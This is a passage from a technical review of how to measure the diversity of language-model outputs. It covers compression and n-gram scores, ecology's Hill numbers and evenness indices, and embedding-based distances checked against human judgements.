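The full articles appear less diverse than their own opening sentences, but the gap disappears when the texts compared are the same length. Length also explains much of StableLM's poor score. A smaller difference between people and models remains, and on this dataset all six models' summaries were more repetitive than the journalists'. On the other dataset, two of the six models' summaries were about as repetitive as the journalists'.

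Compression ratio correlated strongly with the type-token ratio and its relatives, so Shaib and colleagues consider it a sufficient substitute for all of them. They found little use for a score based on BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings, because it barely distinguished human from model text. They recommend reporting average length along with four scores:

- compression ratio
- compression ratio after replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, which reveals repeated sentence patterns
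- self-repetition, which counts how many other outputs contain each 4-gram of an output, adds up the counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm, then averages over outputs
- self-BLEU

The case for self-BLEU is the weakest. Shaib and colleagues include it because it correlates little with the other scores. But self-BLEU was 0.003 or less for seven of the nine kinds of text in the table's dataset, so the correlation may be low only because the score hardly varied.

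Cutting texts to equal length also has drawbacks. It hides repetition near the end of long outputs, and adding a model with shorter outputs means recalculating every score.

### Vocabulary, grammar and meaning

A varied vocabulary doesn't imply varied content. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, tested this with six open models on five tasks, using 10,000 prompts per task and one output per prompt. They measured three kinds of diversity:

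- **Lexical:** the share of distinct n-grams, averaged over n from 1 to 3. They always drew 40,000 n-grams at random, which removes most of the length bias.
- **Syntactic:** the average distance between sentences' grammatical structures, represented as trees.
- **Semantic:** the average distance between sentence embeddings.

Lexical diversity had almost no correlation with syntactic diversity (0.13) or semantic diversity (−0.14). Syntactic and semantic diversity were moderately correlated (0.55). How the models compared with people depended on the task, as these scores out of 100 show.

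| | Stories: people | Stories: models | Dialogue: people | Dialogue: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 59.0 | 52.3–56.9 | 40.3 | 40.7–50.5 |
| Syntactic | 65.4 | 52.6–58.1 | 72.0 | 60.2–69.9 |
| Semantic | 44.9 | 41.9–43.9 | 44.4 | 45.3–46.7 |

All six models scored lower than people on every measure of diversity in stories. In dialogue, they scored higher than people on diversity of vocabulary and meaning, but the human conversations came from scripts written for learners of English, so the human scores were easy to exceed.

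On the story task, the instruction-tuned models had higher lexical diversity than the base models but lower syntactic and semantic diversity. A researcher who measured only vocabulary would conclude that post-training had made the stories more diverse. EAD can likewise rise during post-training while semantic diversity falls. Lexical diversity was also exceptionally high in an untrained model, because it produced random tokens.

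Guo and colleagues sampled one output per prompt, so their scores measure variety across prompts. A model that always wrote the same story for a given prompt could still score well.

### Templates and repeated wording

Phrase counts work well for detecting repeated wording. Within a single output, they can reveal a model stuck in a loop. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a score called seq-rep-n, which is 1 minus the share of n-grams that are distinct. Across outputs, the self-repetition measure detects stock phrases of four or more words, like a chatbot's "I don't know what you are talking about".

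These measures can also detect subtler changes if the texts are similar in length. Shaib and colleagues scored essays that people had written alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The essays averaged 370 to 375 words in all three groups. The compression ratio was 2.90 for essays written alone, 2.94 with GPT-3 and 3.06 with InstructGPT, and the other four scores they report ranked the groups in the same order.

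Counting sequences of parts of speech instead of words also finds templates, in which the words change but the grammatical pattern stays the same. In the story task, Guo and colleagues found patterns that were common in the models' writing but rare in people's. One was a pronoun, noun, verb, preposition and noun, as in "its feathers stained with blood". Shaib and colleagues' software highlights such patterns in the outputs, along with exact repeats of two to ten words, so a researcher can read the passages that contributed to a score and judge whether the repetition matters.

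## Richness, evenness and effective numbers

Sorting a model's outputs into types gives a list of each type's share of the total. In the dinner example, the lasagne-heavy model's five dishes have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A diversity index reduces this list to one number, and Hill numbers express it as an equivalent number of equally common types.

### Deriving the Hill number

Suppose someone picks one of the model's ten answers at random, puts it back and picks again. The chance of getting the same dish twice, which ecologists call the Simpson concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. With D equally common dishes, the chance would be 1/D. Setting 1/D equal to 0.40 gives D = 2.5, so by this measure the model's answers are as diverse as 2.5 equally common dishes would be.

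*Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) applies the same procedure to every index that depends on the sum of p_i^q, where p_i is the share of type i and q is a number the researcher chooses.

1. If D types are equally common, each has a share of 1/D, and the sum is D × (1/D)^q = D^(1−q).
2. Set this equal to the sum for the actual shares: D^(1−q) = Σ p_i^q.
3. Raise both sides to the power 1/(1−q).

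The result is the Hill number of order q:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

Many of ecology's competing indices are the same measure on different scales. For example, the Simpson concentration, its reciprocal and the Gini–Simpson index (1 minus the concentration) all convert to the same effective number, 2.5 dishes.

Four orders are especially useful:

- **q = 0.** Any positive share to the power 0 is 1, so the sum counts the types. This is richness, 5 for the lasagne-heavy model.
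- **q = 1.** The exponent would be 1/0, but as q approaches 1 the Hill number approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). For the lasagne-heavy model this is 3.4.
- **q = 2.** This is the inverse Simpson concentration, 1/Σ p_i², which gives 2.5.
- **q = infinity.** As q grows, the largest share dominates the sum, and the Hill number approaches 1 divided by that share. Here that is 1/0.6, or 1.7.

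The limit at q = 1 follows from taking logarithms, which gives ln D_q = ln(Σ p_i^q) ÷ (1 − q). At q = 1 the top and bottom of this fraction are both zero, so the limit is the ratio of their slopes. The top has slope Σ p_i ln p_i and the bottom has slope −1, so the limit of ln D_q is the Shannon entropy.

Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, describes the Hill number as 1 divided by the average share. If each of the ten answers is labelled with the share of its dish, six answers carry 0.6 and four carry 0.1. The ordinary mean of these labels is 0.40, which again gives a Hill number of 2.5. The geometric mean is 0.29, which gives 3.4, and the harmonic mean is 0.20, which gives 5. A set of outputs is diverse if its members belong, on average, to rare types, and the order q determines the kind of average. According to Jost, orders below 1 give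 extra weight to rare types, orders above 1 give extra weight to common ones, and order 1 weights every type exactly by its share.

### The case for effective numbers

Jost begins with two communities of equally common species, one with sixteen species and the other with eight. Almost any biologist would call the first twice as diverse, but their Shannon entropies are 4 and 3 bits. Jost compares using entropy as diversity to using a sphere's radius as its volume. The radius rises with the volume, but an engineer who substituted one for the other would get dangerously wrong answers.

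The general form of this requirement is the replication principle. If two collections of equal size have the same diversity and no types in common, pooling them should double the diversity. Hill numbers satisfy this principle at every order. Pooling halves every share and doubles the number of terms in the sum, so the sum changes by a factor of 2 × (1/2)^q = 2^(1−q). Raising that factor to the power 1/(1−q) gives 2. Shannon entropy instead rises by ln 2, about 0.69, however large it was before.

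In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold imagine a meteorite hitting an island with 10,000 equally common species, wiping out 90 percent of them and leaving the rest untouched.

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.9999 | 0.9990 | 0.09% |
| Shannon entropy | 9.21 | 6.91 | 25% |
| Hill number of any order | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The Gini–Simpson index correctly gives the probability that two randomly chosen organisms belong to different species, which is close to 1 both before and after the impact. It misleads only when someone reads a percentage change in the index as a percentage change in diversity.

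Smaller changes cause the same confusion. In Jost's example, an experiment lowers entropy from 4.5 to 4.1. That corresponds to a fall from 90 species to 60, though researchers would usually call the difference in entropy small. Similarly, entropy fell by 33 percent in He and colleagues' research loop, while the effective number of kinds of edit fell by 44 percent. *What and Whose Knowledge?* uses the Hill number of order 1 partly because a model with double the score is effectively twice as diverse.

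Leinster (2020), in a book also called *Entropy and diversity*, proves that Hill numbers are the only diversity measures with certain natural properties. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), a genetics letter, summarises these properties as the replication principle and five other conditions. Researchers had proposed four measures of how many gene variants contribute to a trait. All four are Hill numbers, and those that give more weight to minor variants produce higher estimates.

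The theorem is persuasive only to those who accept its conditions, and Ricotta and Feoli would not accept replication for every purpose, because they think a sixth species can matter much more than a 501st. The theorem also does not specify q, and it covers only measures based on shares, which treat carbonara and ravioli as no more alike than carbonara and miso soup.

### Two models with twenty answers each

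Suppose model A suggests a dish 20 times. It names one dish four times, two dishes three times each, two dishes twice each and six dishes once each. After post-training it becomes model B, which names one dish 14 times, another twice and four dishes once each.

For order 2, the squared counts sum to 48 for model A and 204 for model B. Dividing these sums by 20² gives concentrations of 0.12 and 0.51, whose reciprocals are 8.3 and 2.0.

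| Order q | Model A | Model B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6 | 45% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 69% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 2.0 | 76% |
| Infinity | 5.0 | 1.4 | 71% |

Post-training removed 45 percent of the diversity as measured by the number of dishes, and 76 percent as measured by the effective number of order 2. Both calculations are correct. The number of dishes fell from eleven to six, but the larger change is that the most common dish went from 20 percent of the answers to 70 percent.

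The orders differ because they give different weight to common and rare dishes. In model B, the favourite dish contributes 0.49 of the 0.51 in the sum of squared shares, while the four dishes named once contribute 0.01 between them. The favourite contributes 0.25 of the model's entropy of 1.08, and the four single dishes contribute 0.60. Newman and Peres-Neto use this kind of breakdown to show how a species' share affects its contribution to each index. A species adds most to Shannon entropy when its share is about 37 percent, whereas its contribution to the Simpson concentration keeps growing with its share.

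Unconverted indices would make the change look smaller. The Gini–Simpson index falls by 44 percent, from 0.88 to 0.49, while the effective number of order 2, calculated from the same concentrations, falls by 76 percent. The entropy falls by 52 percent and its exponential by 69 percent. Two papers could therefore report very different losses from identical outputs if only one converted its index.

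These figures describe only the twenty sampled answers. Model A named six dishes only once each, which suggests that more answers would include new dishes, so its richness in particular depends on the sample size.

### Diversity profiles

Model A is more diverse than model B at every order. For other pairs, which model is more diverse depends on the order. For example, model C might name one dish 11 times and nine others once each, while model D names five dishes four times each.

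| Order q | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Infinity | 1.8 | 5 |

A diversity profile is a graph of the Hill number against q. The profiles of models C and D cross at a q of about 1.1, so model C is more diverse below that value and model D is more diverse above it. Which model is better depends on how it is used. Someone who reads all twenty suggestions gets ten different dishes from model C and five from model D. If thousands of people each ask once, two of them chosen at random will get the same dish about 33 percent of the time from model C and about 20 percent from model D.

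This happens in real communities too. In one of Leinster and Cobbold's examples, a forest's understorey is more diverse than its canopy unless one cares only about dominance.

A profile never rises as q increases, and it is flat only if all the types are equally common. A steep fall therefore indicates that a few types dominate. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies Hill numbers to AI-generated images of places, illustrates this with two forests. One has a Hill number of 10 at every order, while the other has two species and a Hill number of about 1.2 at order 2. In Leinster's more extreme example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99 percent of all great apes are human, so the Hill number falls from 8 at order 0 to barely above 1 at order 1.

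For these reasons, a paper should report the whole profile, or at least the values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity. If one model's profile lies above another's throughout, as with models A and B, q affects the size of the gap but not the ranking. If the profiles cross, reporting a single order would hide that the ranking changes with q, and a researcher who chose the order after seeing the results could make either model look more diverse. Leinster shows that the full profile also determines the complete set of shares, though not which type has which share.

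In a 1975 passage that Leinster and Cobbold quote, the ecologist E. C. Pielou called it "totally unfounded" to believe that one diversity index can give a full understanding of a community's structure.

### Measuring evenness

A researcher may want to know whether a model has lost types or merely favours one of them more than before. Richness shows whether types have been lost. A separate score for evenness could show the change in favour, but ecologists have argued for more than fifty years about how to build one.

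They do agree on some points. Gregorius and Gillet, in *The concept of evenness/unevenness*, discuss the principle of transfers, under which diversity should never decrease when the shares of two types move closer together and all else stays the same. If the lasagne-heavy model swapped one of its six lasagnes for a second lentil curry, no reasonable index should fall.

The most direct evenness score is the effective number divided by richness. It reaches 1 when all types are equally common, and at order 2 it is 0.76 for model A and 0.33 for model B. Tuomisto defines evenness as this proportion, and in *An updated consumer's guide to evenness and related indices* proposes that ecologists reserve the term "evenness" for a single phenomenon and use other names for indices that measure something else.

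The difficulty is that the ratio's lowest possible value depends on richness. An effective number cannot be less than 1, so with S types the ratio is at least 1/S, which is 0.5 for two types and 0.1 for ten. A model that names one dish 19 times and another once has an evenness of 0.55 at order 2, well above model C's 0.31, even though its most common dish makes up 95 percent of its answers and model C's makes up 55 percent.

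Pielou's index J avoids this by dividing the Shannon entropy by its maximum, ln S, so the score runs from 0 to 1 for any number of types. J is 0.29 for the model that names one dish 19 times and 0.73 for model C, which fits the intuitive ranking. But a comparison in Jost (2010), *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity*, shows that J also has a drawback. In every community below, the effective number is half the richness.

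| Species | Effective number ÷ richness | Pielou's J |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

Pooling two similar communities that share no species raises J but leaves the ratio unchanged. Jost argues that relative measures like J cannot and should not stay constant under such pooling, because they compare a community with the most and least even communities possible at the same richness.

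Jost also calls it "mathematically impossible" to split diversity into independent components for richness and evenness, which is the idea behind the search for an evenness score. The ratio has a minimum of 1/S, so richness limits the values it can take. Jost instead splits richness into diversity times an inequality factor. At order 2, model A's 11 dishes are 8.3 effective dishes times an inequality factor of 1.3, and model B's 6 dishes are 2.0 times 3.1. The effective number places no upper limit on the inequality factor, so these two components can vary independently.

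Kvålseth (2024), in *Diversity analysis*, notes that studies of whether richness and evenness depend on each other have given contradictory results, though most suggest only a weak correlation. The mathematical limit still applies even if the correlation across real communities is weak, and it has the most effect when there are few types. This is common with language models, which may give only two or three distinct answers to a prompt.

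There is still no standard index of evenness. *Quantifying evenness and linking it to diversity, beta diversity, and similarity* treats evenness as closeness to a perfectly even community and derives five classes of index from five ways of measuring that closeness. All five use only richness and a Hill number of some higher order, so readers can calculate whichever evenness index they prefer from a reported diversity profile. A paper that reports evenness without a profile should also report richness.

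### Variety, balance and disparity

Van Dam goes further and separates all three of Stirling's properties:

diversity = variety × balance × disparity

Variety is richness. Balance is the effective number at order 1 divided by richness, and Jost objects to the minimum of this ratio. Disparity measures how little the types overlap in their features, and it equals 1 when they share no features. Multiplying variety by balance and disparity cannot raise the count of types, so the product is still an effective number.

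Van Dam measures disparity by comparing features across the whole collection. In one example, three industries each employ three occupations in equal numbers. If no two industries share an occupation, the economy has nine occupations and an average industry has three, so there are 9 ÷ 3 = 3 wholly distinct industries. If all three industries share one occupation, the economy has 6.24 effective occupations, which gives 6.24 ÷ 3 = 2.08 distinct industries. Variety is still 3 and balance is still 1, so disparity is 2.08 ÷ 3 = 0.69.

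The decomposition is useful when the components move in opposite directions. Van Dam applied it to United States census data from 1850 to 2010, with 147 types of industry and 269 types of occupation. Richness, the number of industries, stayed between 120 and 140 for most of the period. The effective number rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960, as workers spread more evenly across industries, and then declined. But industries also became more alike in the occupations they employed. With that overlap included, diversity fell from about ten distinct industries in 1850 to about four in 2000, a fall that neither richness nor entropy would have shown.

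The same approach could apply to the dinner models, with dishes as types and ingredients as features. The lasagne-heavy model would lose diversity mainly because its balance is 0.68. The all-pasta model has perfect balance but would lose diversity because its disparity is low. Average distance could not show which of these was the cause.

Chen and Grinfeld (2024), in *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness*, object to van Dam's balance term because it is highest when all types are equally common, and equal shares may not maximise diversity when some types resemble each other. In their example, two species belong to one genus and a third to another. Diversity is highest when the two related species each make up 28.6 percent of the community and the third makes up 42.9 percent. Similarly, a menu of lasagne, cannelloni and miso soup is more varied if the soup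 appears somewhat more often than either pasta dish.

Chen and Grinfeld therefore measure balance against the greatest diversity possible for the given types. To make the three components multiply to the total, they have to redefine richness as a mixture of that maximum and the Hill number. Their balance term is more consistent than van Dam's, but their richness term is no longer a count that a reader could check. For language models, van Dam's version is easier to interpret, as long as the types are reasonably distinct.

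### The dispute over "true" diversity

Jost called the converted numbers "true diversities" to distinguish them from indices such as entropy. Hoffmann and Hoffmann objected in *Is there a "true" diversity?* (2008) that this quantity "is not what the name suggests". Jost replied in 2009 with *Mismeasuring biological diversity*. Estève and colleagues include the exchange in ecology's wider debate about how a diversity score should behave, for example when two dissimilar communities merge.

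A diversity measure cannot have every desirable property. Hoffmann's *Concavity and additivity in diversity measurement* examines two properties of Shannon entropy that conflict when it is generalised. One of these, concavity, guarantees that a pooled collection never scores below the average of its parts.

With Hill numbers, the pooled outputs of two models can be less diverse than the two models are on average. If one model always gives the same answer and another gives 100 equally common answers, none of them shared with the first, their diversities at order 2 are 1 and 100, which average 50.5. A pool with equal numbers of outputs from each has a diversity of only 4.0, because half of it is a single answer.

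Jost had dealt with this objection in 2006, when another ecologist, C. J. Keylock, raised it. The solution is to average the underlying indices first and then convert the result, as statisticians average variances and then take a square root to get a standard deviation. The Gini–Simpson indices of the two models are 0 and 0.99, and their average, 0.495, converts to an effective number of 2.0. The pooled diversity of 4.0 is twice that, as it should be for two models with no answers in common. Researchers should therefore not average Hill numbers directly across prompts or models.

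The word "true" also suggests more than Jost's argument supports. The meteorite example is strong evidence that effective numbers are the right units for statements like "diversity fell by half". But "true" could also mean that a community has one correct diversity value, and Hill numbers count against that because their value depends on q. Jost regards order 1 as special because it favours neither rare nor common species, but he also accepts that raw indices are useful for particular purposes, which he says was Hurlbert's real point.

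Newman and Peres-Neto think the disagreement will never end. They describe biodiversity as an "essentially contested concept", a term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Such a concept has several components, and people use it to express approval as well as to describe facts, so reasonable people who weigh the components differently will apply the concept differently. Newman and Peres-Neto's other examples include fairness in sentencing and the artistic value of a work. Better data or sharper definitions would not settle these disputes, because the parties disagree about what is valuable.

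The disagreement affects which places governments protect. The Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, an international agreement adopted in 2022, calls for action to reduce losses in "areas of high biodiversity importance" but acknowledges that such areas have no single definition, so governments have to choose one.

Newman and Peres-Neto class the replication principle and the use of effective numbers as technical requirements, which make a measure coherent once someone has decided what it should capture. They class the choice of q as a value judgement. On this view, Jost can be largely right about units even if his critics are right that no single number is the true diversity.

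The boundary between the two is less clear than this suggests, because Newman and Peres-Neto concede that adopting the replication principle favours a view of diversity as something that multiplies. A developer who wants a chatbot to present several positions on a political question may care a lot about going from one position to two and hardly at all about going from 20 to 40, although Hill numbers count both as a doubling.

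## Distances between embeddings and their match with human judgement

Hill numbers don't account for how similar two types are. They also require sorting outputs into types, which rarely works cleanly for stories and other long texts. Many researchers therefore skip the sorting and estimate how far apart each pair of outputs is in meaning. They calculate these distances from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts.

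### Turning texts into distances

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers. The list has the same length for every text, often several hundred numbers or about a thousand. Sentence-BERT, a widely used example, works as follows:

1. Split the text into tokens.
2. Use the language model BERT to compute a list of numbers for each token. These depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different list in "river bank" than in "bank loan".
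3. Average the lists of all the tokens. The average is the embedding.

Sentence-BERT trains a network on pairs of sentences that people have labelled for entailment or rated for similarity, so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

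where the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04.

### Mean pairwise distance and Rao's quadratic entropy

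The most common semantic measure of diversity is the average of these distances over all pairs of outputs. For n outputs with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

mean pairwise distance = (sum over all pairs of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j)) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, describe the general method for measuring diversity by averaging any sentence-similarity score over all pairs of sentences and reversing the sign.

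Ecologists have a nearly identical measure, named after the statistician C. R. Rao. Rao's quadratic entropy is the expected distance between two individuals if someone picks one at random, puts it back and picks again:

Q = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j d_ij

Here p_i is the share of type i and d_ij is the distance between types i and j. If all types lie at distance 1 from each other, Q is the Gini–Simpson index. Mean pairwise distance comes from treating every output as its own type:

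1. Every share is 1/n, so Q is the sum of all the distances d_ij divided by n².
2. An output is at distance 0 from itself, and every other pair appears twice in the sum. The sum is therefore n(n − 1) times the mean pairwise distance.
3. Dividing by n² gives Q = mean pairwise distance × (n − 1)/n.

The two measures differ only because Rao's Q includes self-pairs, in which an output is compared with itself. With ten outputs, Q is 90 percent of the mean pairwise distance, and with 100 outputs it is 99 percent. For the balanced dinner model, whose mean pairwise distance is 0.89, Q is 0.80. One advantage of leaving out self-pairs is that the expected score doesn't rise merely because a researcher draws more outputs.

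Like the Gini–Simpson index, mean pairwise distance is not an effective number, so a 10 percent fall in it doesn't mean that a model lost 10 percent of its diversity.

### Two clusters or one cloud

An average over pairs also doesn't show how the outputs are arranged. Two sets of six story premises could have the same average distance even if one contains three versions of a premise about a lighthouse keeper and three of a premise about a bank robbery, while the other contains six distinct premises that are moderately similar to each other.

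| | Two ideas | Six ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that share an idea | 6 pairs at 0.06 | none |
| Pairs with different ideas | 9 pairs at 0.46 | 15 pairs at 0.30 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean distance to the nearest other output | 0.06 | 0.30 |

If every embedding has length 1, Rao's Q depends only on L, the length of the average embedding. The cosine similarity of two such embeddings is their dot product, and averaging it over all pairs, including self-pairs, gives L². Rao's Q is therefore 1 − L².

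Real outputs show the problem too. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) had GPT-4-turbo write sets of four sentences, with each set built around a few given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". They replaced two sentences in each set with paraphrases of the other two. The mean pairwise distance fell by only a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20, while the mean distance to the nearest other sentence fell by 85 percent, from 0.20 to 0.03.

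The nearest-neighbour distance has the opposite weakness. A model that wrote 50 different ideas twice each would score close to zero.

### Narrow ranges, long texts and style

Answers to one prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are already similar. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of language-model agents discuss 20 research topics and write proposals. They compared five ways of organising a group, each producing 50 proposals per topic. The mean pairwise distance ranged from 0.225 for the least varied arrangement to 0.311 for the most varied, a spread of less than a tenth of the scale from 0 to 1.

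Readers can't tell from embedding distances alone whether a difference of 0.02 is trivial or large. Researchers could help by reporting two reference points from the same embedding model, with the mean distance between paraphrases of one answer as a floor and the mean distance between answers to unrelated prompts as a ceiling.

Long texts cause a different problem, because a novel chapter and a one-line joke get embeddings of the same size. A twist that reverses the meaning of a story may take up one sentence in a hundred and barely change the embedding. Some embedding models also accept only short inputs. By default, the popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off everything after the first 256 tokens, so two stories with similar openings could get similar embeddings even if they continue differently. Splitting a text into chunks and averaging their embeddings avoids the cut-off but loses the order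 of the chunks.

For these reasons, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared long stories by their plot structure, using turning points, and by how emotional intensity rose and fell, instead of relying on single embeddings.

Embeddings also respond to style, format and nonsense. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo for grammatical sentences that made no sense, the mean pairwise distance rose from 0.27 to 0.42. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), a base model scored as more diverse by cosine distance than its post-trained versions, although very few of the programs it wrote were valid.

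Chen and colleagues tried to limit the effect of style by making every proposal follow one template, with a title, background, hypothesis and method. Comparisons of base and post-trained models rarely use a shared template. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a base model and its post-trained version agree on most tokens and often differ on stylistic ones, such as line breaks and function words. If post-training gives every answer the same layout, the distances between answers could shrink even if the ideas vary as much as before.

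Small but important differences in content can have too little effect, as with the contradictory answers that Hoche and colleagues tested.

### Tevet and Berant's two tests

Validating a diversity measure is difficult because nobody knows the true diversity of a set of texts. Tevet and Berant avoided this problem by varying a setting that controlled the diversity of the sets they produced. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and that setting. The correlation is 1 if the two put the sets in the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

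In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The tasks were to end a four-sentence story, reply to a Reddit comment and continue a three-word prompt.

In the content test, each worker wrote five responses to a prompt, making them as different as possible in content and structure. The worker then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times. The wording varies in both sets, but only the first set varies much in content. Tevet and Berant collected 100 sets of each kind for each task. Other workers gave each set ten diversity ratings from 1 to 5.

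The table shows the rank correlations. BERTScore compares texts through the embeddings of their individual tokens.

| Measure | Temperature: endings | Temperature: replies | Temperature: continuations | Content: endings | Content: replies | Content: continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
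| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature best and content worst. Sentence-BERT did much better on content, but people beat every automatic measure on all three tasks. Tevet and Berant conclude that automatic measures capture the form of a text better than its content, and that temperature mostly changes form.

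The evidence for the claim about temperature is indirect, because it rests on human ratings tracking temperature less closely than word counts do. Whether they do depends on the kind of correlation. For replies, a word-based measure had a higher rank correlation with temperature than human ratings did, but a lower linear correlation (0.60 against 0.77), because its scores were already high at low temperatures.

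The content test has only two levels of diversity, so a measure that gives every set a different score can't exceed a rank correlation of about 0.87, even if it separates the two groups perfectly. The human score of 0.85 for story endings is therefore almost as high as possible. With the best possible cut-off, human ratings sorted 95 percent of the story sets correctly, Sentence-BERT 90 percent and distinct-n 77 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was lower for replies, at 81 percent for human ratings and 79 percent for Sentence-BERT.

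Varied content usually brings varied vocabulary, so an embedding measure could have succeeded by responding to words alone. To rule this out, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 across which distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. Sentence-BERT's correlations on these were still between 0.53 and 0.73, which is good evidence that embeddings capture some meaning beyond word choice. BERTScore's were only 0.33 to 0.35.

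Tevet and Berant also had workers rate the similarity of each pair of replies in a set, then averaged the ratings. These averages correlated with temperature at 0.74, compared with 0.81 when workers rated the whole set at once, and cost three times as much to collect. Averaging over pairs, as mean pairwise distance does, may therefore lose information even when people make the comparisons, although the pairwise ratings used five replies per set instead of ten.

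The content test is a limited guide to current practice. Its low-diversity sets consist entirely of paraphrases, which Sentence-BERT was trained to recognise. The test includes no partly similar texts, such as stories with the same plot but new characters, which language models often produce. People wrote all the texts in the test. Shypula and colleagues point out that embedding models mostly learn from human writing, and that to their knowledge nobody had tested whether these measures capture the meaning of model outputs.

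### Later comparisons with people

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala came closer to such a test by comparing 12 measures on sets of sentences that models had written. They used GPT-4o to score the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, then counted how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. They left out pairs whose scores differed by less than half a point, which removed the hardest comparisons.

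On the main dataset, measures based on embeddings agreed with GPT-4o on 72 to 81 percent of pairs. Self-BLEU agreed on 48 to 53 percent, which is about chance. But half of the comparison used deliberately bad text, such as nonsense and sentences with their words shuffled. The table shows the ranges across the three models that wrote the sentences.

| Agreement with GPT-4o | Good sentences | Bad sentences |
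|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 72–74% | 70–87% |
| Self-BLEU (phrases of up to three words) | 67–74% | 28–40% |

Most of the advantage of embeddings therefore came from the bad text. On good sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU did slightly better than mean cosine distance. The labels also came from GPT-4o, which was instructed not to count nonsense as diverse. Five people who judged 70 pairs of good sets agreed with GPT-4o 80.6 percent of the time on average, so the labels are reasonable but imperfect.

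Chen and colleagues compared measures directly with human judgement. Five doctoral students in AI each compared 100 pairs of proposal sets and chose the set in each pair whose research ideas were more diverse. Mean pairwise distance matched the majority choice in 81 percent of cases, and the Vendi Score, an effective number computed from the same similarities, matched it in 87 percent.

This is useful evidence that embeddings can rank sets of research proposals roughly as experts do, but much weaker evidence that the Vendi Score is the better measure. If all five students judged the same 100 pairs, the two measures differ by six comparisons, which could easily be chance. With a sample of that size, a 95 percent confidence interval for the Vendi Score's agreement runs from about 79 to 92 percent.

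Chen and colleagues also report 82 percent agreement for a third measure, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each proposal and the group's average embedding. For embeddings of length 1, that average similarity equals L, the length of the average embedding, so this measure is 1 − L while Rao's Q is 1 − L². The published averages are consistent with this. The most varied arrangement has an L of 0.83, which gives 1 − L² = 0.311, the same as its reported mean distance. Because both measures depend only on L, the 82 percent is not independent confirmation of the 81 percent.

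High agreement can also be uninformative when one method nearly always wins. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which copies of a language model criticise and revise each other's answers before one is selected, and introduced Creative-MAD, a version designed to keep the answers varied. In a pilot with 40 prompts, two people judged 20 prompts each and found Creative-MAD more diverse than standard debate for 35 of the 40. The Vendi Score was higher for Creative-MAD on 38, and it agreed with the human judgements in 88 percent of cases.

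With totals this lopsided, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree about 84 percent of the time. A rule that always chose Creative-MAD would have matched people on 35 of 40 prompts, or 88 percent. The pilot supports the claim that people see more variety in Creative-MAD's answers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the Vendi Score can identify the more diverse set on a particular prompt.

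Disagreement among human judges limits how well any measure can match their judgements. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.45 for Zhang and colleagues' five judges and 0.27 for the four experts who compared the diversity of outputs for Wang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues don't report agreement among their students, so it is unclear whether 81 percent is close to the best any measure could achieve or well below it.

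### Changing the embedding model

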